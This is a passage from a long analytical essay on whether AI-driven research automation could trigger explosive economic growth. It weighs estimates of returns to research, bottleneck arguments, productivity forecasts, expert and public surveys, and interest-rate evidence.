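| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | not given |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
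| Cunningham and colleagues | AI models | 1 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the estimates for software are well above the one for the whole economy, but most are so close to 1 that a small error would change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. The errors are probably not small, since Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in AI algorithms that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all methods combined. If research effort triples each year, those rates imply returns of about 0.4 to 2.1.

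One reason for the spread is that it is unclear what the measured progress consists of. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that most of it may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and that much of the rest may come from a few methods that help mainly in very large models. Improvements from such methods would be hard to continue without more computing power. Epoch AI also thinks some past analyses assumed too little software progress, which would make an explosion look less likely than it is.

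Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill tried counting published papers, then combining OpenAI's staff and computing power. Both measures miss ideas from elsewhere. Language models, for example, use a technique called residual connections that came largely from work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated returns.

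The estimates also come from research done while computing power for experiments was growing quickly. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow while the supply of chips stayed nearly fixed. Ho and Whitfill find that, under one simple assumption about how researchers and experiments combine, this cuts all their estimates by two thirds, to below 1. The size of the reduction is uncertain, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two versions of its model.

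Another problem with Jones's equation is that it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. It implies, in Tadepalli's example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both must improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people slow down the whole research process, and a fixed supply of computing has to cover more tasks as AI becomes more capable.

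The figure for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, against a threshold of 1. The figure for efficiency is 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The more useful finding is that better measurements of efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

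Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much each improvement in AI must help researchers for progress to sustain itself. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the recent past is at most 9%, although they think the figure is rising. By these estimates, AI already contributes to its own improvement, but not yet enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

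If the loop sustained itself, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Progress might then continue through hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives higher odds to the loops that depend more on factories, about 65% for a loop through better chip designs and about 80% for a loop through building more chips.

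### From better software to more factories

An explosion in software would not necessarily raise world product. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Computers can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, so AI may improve rapidly at that work, and at much of mathematics and programming, but slowly at tasks whose results are harder to judge.

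Research in other fields could help turn a software explosion into wider growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. This creates two feedback loops, one through technology and one through money, and each can make up for weakness in the other. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent that outcome in this model if automation advances fast enough.

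MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research capacity of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, as models improve and companies buy more chips to run them. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. As long as AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI matches the human contribution, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

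They call the next stage a technology explosion, and ask what it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. With returns to research of about 0.31, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, for a total rise of roughly 600-fold over ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. Returns don't need to exceed 1 here, because chips and better AI supply the extra effort from outside the fields that benefit. The faster progress would last only as long as that supply kept growing.

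These results depend heavily on the form of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Philip Trammell with an alternative in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, as it might if experiments have to be done in sequence. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because fields such as mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments and AI could plan the necessary experiments much better.

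The last stage is an industrial explosion. AI would first design robots and direct the people who build them. As the robots improved, they would take over mining, manufacturing and construction, and build power stations, chip factories and more robots. Human labour would no longer limit industrial output, and the additional chips would allow more AI research.

This requires robots that are skilful and cheap. Skill is largely a software problem, which an intelligence explosion should help to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the cost of robots to that of solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut their price by about 97.5%.

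How fast such an industry could grow depends on how quickly it could copy itself. Power stations and advanced factories now take one to three years to build. If automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years and used three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. A calculation based on costs gives a faster rate. A $100,000 robot that worked almost around the clock could replace about five people earning $50,000 each. Even after $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so reinvesting its earnings could double the number of robots about twice a year.

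Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as evidence that growth could eventually be even faster. But flies feed on material that other organisms have made, so they are a poor guide to machines that must start from ore. Energy would not limit growth early on, since solar collectors covering less than 2% of the world's deserts or oceans could supply a hundred times what people use today.

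Doubling every two and a half years means growth of about 32% a year, just above Davidson's threshold and six times as fast as the 15-year doubling of the industrial era. Doubling every six months would be 30 times as fast. To match the jump from farming to industry, which Hanson put at about 60-fold, the economy would have to double every three months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply these rates to physical industry, not to world product. When a sector becomes much more productive, its prices can fall so far that its share of the economy shrinks. This happened to American farming, which now makes up less than 1% of output. If the same happened to manufacturing, the number of factories could double every year or two while world product grew much more slowly, because people would spend most of their money on the things machines still could not make cheaper.

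## The case against a third turning point

Some sceptics of a third turning point expect the work AI does well to shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did in America. The work that machines cannot speed up would then limit growth. Others point to slow adoption, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, or the limits of energy and matter. Few sceptics think AI is unimportant, and some expect it to speed up growth eventually.

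### Bottlenecks and weak links

Bottlenecks limit any kind of work in the same way they limit research. If a share *s* of the working time disappears, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 2 when 50% of the time disappears, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with factory goods, and people who still want such services spend a growing share of their income on them. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the idea to an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing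 100 times as fast, the economy may only double in size, because essays can't replace buildings. The doubling assumes that half the workforce used to write and nearly all the writers become builders.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use Baumol's effect to explain why growth can stay steady even when almost everything is automated. The things machines make become cheap and take up a smaller share of total spending.

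Charles Jones has since developed this argument, calling the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), his main historical evidence is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, but none visibly changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

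Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is now the share of the economy's spending that pays for those tasks. The other quantity, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The table gives the result for three values of σ. The 90% row is hypothetical.

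| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (half of all labour) | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nine tenths of the economy | 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which perfect automation of all cognitive work raises output by only 19%. The result is very sensitive to σ, as the bottom row shows. The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain at the same σ would be about 48%. Either gain would be a one-off rise in the level of output rather than a turning point in growth.

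A turning point would require the set of automated tasks to keep growing. Jones and Tonetti simulate this too, and growth explodes if machines can eventually do everything. But some tasks may always need people. Their examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If such tasks make up 5% of the total, automating the other 95% perfectly raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.

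How quickly growth accelerates depends on how fast machines improve. In one simulation, they improve as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people.

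Even in the slower simulation, which sceptics often cite, growth approaches 19% a year in the very distant future if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero. The historical data behind the simulation are also weak. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list an industry's essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half that, machines' yearly rate of improvement exceeded people's by at least 0.1 percentage points, rather than at least 3.6.

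Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that inventors can aim at the bottlenecks. A task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, so anyone who automates it could make a lot of money. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Both replies accept the arithmetic and dispute only how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti's history partly supports each side. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, so the economy has grown by removing weak links. But people have been removing them for 150 years without pushing growth much above 2%.

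### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the gains from AI task by task in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. AI could affect tasks that produce 20% of output, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. On those tasks it would save 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value they produce. Multiplying 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5% gives a 0.66% rise over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, in productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital.

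Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. In 2026 Anton Korinek, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, Jones and others used a similar approach to work out three scenarios for 2030. The table compares the inputs, with Korinek's cost savings converted from logarithms to percentages.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
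|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of it that AI reaches | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work reached | 4.6% | 30% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

Acemoglu's estimate differs from the higher ones mostly because it assumes AI will affect less of the economy. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI would make the 2030 economy 1.6% larger in Korinek's modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one.

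Acemoglu's figure for reach is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. He combined a 2023 study of tasks exposed to language models with a study of which computer-vision tasks were worth automating, and both looked at the technology of the time. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object that the low growth forecasts consider only models such as GPT-4. On one test of ten kinds of mental ability, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Running a model has also become much cheaper, which makes more tasks worth automating. Acemoglu acknowledged in Fortune (2024) that AI might soon do "much more than the 4.6%" he estimated, or transform science, but he thought neither was likely.

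The progress has not changed Acemoglu's conclusion. In April 2026, he denied that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June, he still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). His position is defensible because his formula counts the tasks for which companies actually use AI, and use grows more slowly than ability. Korinek's modest scenario has a reach of 4% in 2030, slightly less than Acemoglu's.

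Even if AI reached every task, the formula would not forecast a third turning point. With the same 27% saving, productivity would rise by about 14% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. That would be a remarkable gain for a decade, but it would then stop, because the formula leaves out the feedback in which cheaper tasks speed up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to this omission, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy after setting aside the most important ones. His estimate is reasonable for what AI tools might add in their first ten years, but it has little bearing on what would happen if AI took over research.

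### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did. They do not mean that it will be trivial. New AI methods can appear within months, but output rises only after companies have turned those methods into reliable products and organisations have rearranged their work around them, which they expect to take decades.

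They expect this for several reasons. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and professionals demand long testing. Much of the knowledge a job requires is known only to the people who do it, so AI has to learn it in real workplaces, where trial and error is slow and costly. High exam scores are poor evidence of usefulness because a lawyer's work, for example, has little in common with a bar exam.

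Factory electrification is the usual precedent. Early on, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" and dated its real momentum to the First World War, more than thirty years after the first power stations. So far AI fits the pattern in one respect. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

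*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) extends the argument to institutions. Makrehchi argues that writing, the printing press, nuclear weapons and the internet all looked like breaks with the past, but new laws and customs eventually brought each under control. He concludes that history contains no true singularities. However, his list of changes that institutions absorbed also includes the industrial revolution, which was a turning point in growth, so a society can adapt to a change and still grow many times faster because of it.

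The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may do much of the adapting itself. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that would join a company like a new employee, read its documents and use its existing software. It would work over the internet, so employers would not need new wiring and would have to change very little else. AI research could also speed up before the rest of the economy adapts.

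None of this changes a hospital's liability rules or speeds up a building permit, and a feedback loop inside a few AI companies would not raise world product until its results spread through the economy. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but it would prevent a third turning point only if it continued however capable AI became.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity had also fallen in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years.

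Jones and Tonetti build this finding into their model by setting φ, the exponent that measures how existing technology affects the search for more, to −2. At that value, each doubling of technology makes the next doubling take eight times as much work, so a fixed number of researchers would need eight times as long for it and 64 times as long for the one after that. On these numbers, an intelligence explosion would require research effort to grow more than eightfold with each doubling of technology.

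But the number of researchers would not be fixed. Moore's law continued for decades despite a collapse in research productivity because companies hired more researchers, and AI could increase research effort much faster than hiring can. The exponent for the whole economy also need not apply to AI software, where estimated returns to research are much closer to the threshold for acceleration. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation also uses a φ of −2, and growth still explodes. Bloom and his co-authors have shown how strong the feedback would have to be, but not that AI cannot reach that strength.

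In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad includes their finding in a wider case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and finds too little of it in the arguments of Good and of two later philosophers, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers's argument works only if more intelligent designers can make proportionately more intelligent machines. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, intelligence grows without limit. If the improvements instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they compound to a total gain of only 21%.

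Thorstad thinks diminishing gains are more likely. Besides scarcer ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits, he points to fields in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. In chess, for example, decades of doubling in computer speed added a fairly steady number of rating points each year.

This last argument depends on the measuring scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Steady growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in odds, and nobody knows which scale better represents intelligence. Other measures of AI do not flatten out this way. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete has doubled about every seven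 months. Ability on that measure has nearly kept pace with computing power, though they caution that the trend may not carry over to real work.

Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. The increasing difficulty of the tasks AI can complete does not prove that one is coming, because people supplied the extra chips, data and research, and a self-sustaining loop would have to run without much of that human input. It is harder to say how heavy the burden should be, because a jump in growth would be extraordinary by the standards of the past two centuries but has happened twice in the past ten thousand years.

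### Energy, matter and people

*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) argues that growth must fall close to zero soon, at least on a cosmic timescale. Much of the argument is arithmetic. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computers kept doubling in power every two years, they would reach the theoretical limit of what a kilogram of matter can compute within 250 years. Another physicist, Tom Murphy, calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, solar panels would have to cover all of the Earth's land within 350 years. After 1,350 years, people would need the Sun's entire output.

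Faster growth would bring these distant dates closer, which makes them relevant to a turning point in this century. Energy use can double fewer than 12 times before the panels needed to supply it cover the land. If it doubled every two and a half years, as the number of automated factories might, it would reach that limit in 29 years. At Hanson's doubling time of two weeks, it would take less than six months. An economy could keep growing beyond that point only by getting much more value out of each unit of energy or by moving into space.

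Physics therefore counts heavily against a long period of the fastest growth that Hanson extrapolates, but much less against a 30-fold or 100-fold expansion. The historian Ian Morris thinks even that would need profound changes. In a remark quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, he argues that the resources people now use could not support an economy about 30 times as large as today's. Growth of 3.5% a year would produce an economy of that size in a century, and growth of 30% a year would do so in 13 years. O'Neill and colleagues also stress how closely output follows the use of energy and materials, but they conclude that explosive growth could be an environmental catastrophe, which is a reason to fear it rather than to think it impossible.

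Vinding also thinks the fastest growth may already be in the past. World product grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and has since doubled three times, but it now grows by about 3%. Through most of history, growth was faster after three doublings than before them. Vinding accepts that the slowdown could be temporary and that Hanson's faster mode might follow. He also accepts that innovation has overcome supposed limits before, though he considers the laws of physics much more secure than old forecasts of food shortages.

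Falling birth rates could end growth without any physical limit. Jones and Tonetti's model shows when they would. Let Φ stand for the strength of the feedback between output and new ideas, and *n* for the growth rate of population. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

The slower simulation's long-run growth rate of 19% comes from a Φ of 0.95 and a population growing by 1% a year. If population stops growing, the same formula gives zero, so the 19% depends on continued population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Falling population is therefore a serious threat to growth only if AI fails to raise Φ above 1, in which case there would be no third turning point anyway.

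### Impossible, or only distant

To show that a third turning point cannot happen, a sceptic must identify a lasting obstacle, such as an essential task that only people can ever do, or returns to research that stay too low however much of the work machines take over. Thorstad comes closest to this position, but he argues against runaway machine intelligence. Growth could also jump without it, if machines merely as capable as people did most of the world's work. *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, accepts that AI can change everything but rejects explosive growth. By its standard, a doubling of productivity would already be groundbreaking.

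Most of the other sceptics dispute only the date. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor write about the coming decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can accelerate once machines have removed the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come later.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, and their paper *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) shows that it can produce explosive growth in an ordinary textbook model. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because too much would have to go right at once. Automation would have to reach the whole economy quickly, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Companies would need customers for the extra output and a reason to invest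 in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gain intact, and AI would have to speed up research enough for technology itself to grow explosively.

Moll and Imas think 4–5% a year would be a more reasonable baseline. At that rate, the economy would double in about 15 years. This is roughly twice the recent American growth rate, far short of a 60-fold jump. They have bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033, but they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. If they win, that will be evidence against forecasts of an imminent change, but it won't rule out a later one.

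For a long time, growth figures may not show which of the two kinds of sceptic is right. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation with three endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep some essential tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls almost to nothing in the second, but all three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

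## How widely the singularity is expected, and how earlier dates have fared

Because growth figures may not settle the argument for decades, it helps to know what informed people expect and how accurate such expectations have been. The main surveys cover human-level AI, faster technological progress or the importance of AI in general. None covers whether growth will speed up as much as it did with farming and industry, so each addresses only part of the prediction.

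### AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences the same questions about an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about 300 of whom answered these questions. One question presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop might make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%.

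For the other questions, researchers had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point and an 80% chance within 30 years. Researchers thus tend to expect a great acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one.

These medians were the same in all three years, although researchers came to expect such machines much sooner. In 2022 they gave even odds of the machines arriving by 2060, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, by 2047. The new models seem to have changed researchers' minds about the date, but not about what will happen afterwards.

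The survey is about technology, not world product. Research has recently raised American productivity by about 1.4% a year, and ten times that is about 14%. Growth at that rate would transform the economy but is less than half the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

An older survey shows how hard it is to get a fair sample. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom used such surveys in his influential book *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. But Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that only 31% of those invited replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the poll's creators. People who answer questions about human-level AI are also likely to take it seriously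 already. AI Impacts avoids relying on such conferences by inviting authors from the whole field, but those who are uninterested can still choose not to reply.

### Professional forecasters

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the closest thing to a question about a third turning point. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, farming at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

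On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. So they saw about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as farming within 14 years. The superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

Silver's scale measures a technology's effects on society as a whole, and a technology can rank high on it without changing the rate of economic growth. Electricity did not visibly change America's long-run growth rate, so the level that experts consider most likely would not by itself be a turning point. The institute did not ask experts to forecast economic growth in that survey.

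It did ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Headlines usually omit this assumption, but without it the experts' forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

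The panel's wording has caused confusion before. In an earlier survey, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this forecast of other people's opinions as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the mistake after criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

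So far the panel has tended to underestimate AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The experts also expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 matched that score soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

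The same thing nearly happened during the spring 2026 survey. The experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Forecasters who expected faster progress did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of predictions for 2025, the typical forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every mental task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a worldview in which automated AI research leads to a surge in AI abilities.

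Their success is a reason to take early dates for human-level AI more seriously than the expert panel does, but it is much weaker evidence about growth. Test scores can rise within months of a new method, while world product also depends on adoption and on the tasks that machines can't speed up, and none of these forecasters has yet shown skill at predicting those. Murphy and colleagues also found that forecasts varied as much between experts as within each expert's own range of uncertainty, so a median leaves out a great deal of disagreement.

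### The public and the people who build AI

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that the two groups disagreed widely about the next few years. The table combines their main results with figures from a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

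| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030, on average | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Users of AI at work who say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

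The researchers calculated the growth rates in the last row by entering each person's answers into the economic model behind Korinek's three scenarios for 2030. Nobody in either group forecast these rates directly. In the model's extreme scenario, the American economy grows by 15% a year, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). The typical staff member's answers imply even faster growth of 17.1% a year, which would double the economy in a little over four years but is still well below Davidson's threshold.

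Anthropic's staff see the most advanced systems every day, which may make them better informed, but they also chose to work at an AI company and stand to gain if it succeeds. The public sample came from an online panel that people join by choice. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public respondents answered "don't know", an option the staff didn't have, and the researchers left those answers out. A repeat survey of 7,613 adults in September gave nearly the same implied growth, 5.6%, so the public result is at least stable.

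It is less clear that the public expects a singularity. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample gave AI an average of 7.25 on Silver's scale, not far above credit cards, and an invention of that importance would hardly more than double American growth. People who say that AI will do a quarter of their work may not have considered what that would mean for the whole economy, or Anthropic's model may overestimate the growth that such modest expectations imply. The model's growth figure is even a little higher than the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

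Americans seem to expect AI to speed up growth somewhat. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October poll of more than 7,300 adults, who thought AI would make the economy grow faster but would not create jobs. Their overall attitude to AI scored 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more negative than positive.

### What long-term interest rates imply

People can answer a survey without risking any money. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked instead for beliefs that people back with money, using the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have even less. If either belief became common, borrowers would have to offer a higher rate to attract savings.

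A standard formula connects the rate, *r*, to expected growth in consumption per person, *g*:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year goes with a real rate of 3%. If investors are certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and 30% for the next twenty, they expect average growth of about 21% over the 30 years, so a 30-year bond has to pay about 22% a year.

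At the end of 2022, 30-year American government bonds paid 1.6% above inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy, or to destroy humanity, within 30 years.

The test is much weaker if investors see explosive growth as merely possible. A bond repayment is worth almost nothing to people who have become very rich, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the futures in which they don't get rich. With the numbers above, a 10% chance of explosive growth raises the 30-year rate from 3% to only about 3.35%, and a 50% chance raises it to 5.3%. Inflation worries or government borrowing could easily hide the smaller rise. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group do not count on a third turning point, but they are compatible with a 10% chance of one, about what Davidson's estimates implied.

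Later evidence is harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term bond rates typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. According to the theory, investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as limitless wealth or extinction, had become less likely. It would be odd for better AI to make investors expect less growth. Perhaps they had feared or hoped for something more dramatic, but a few releases over two years are not enough to tell.

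### A movement and a field of study

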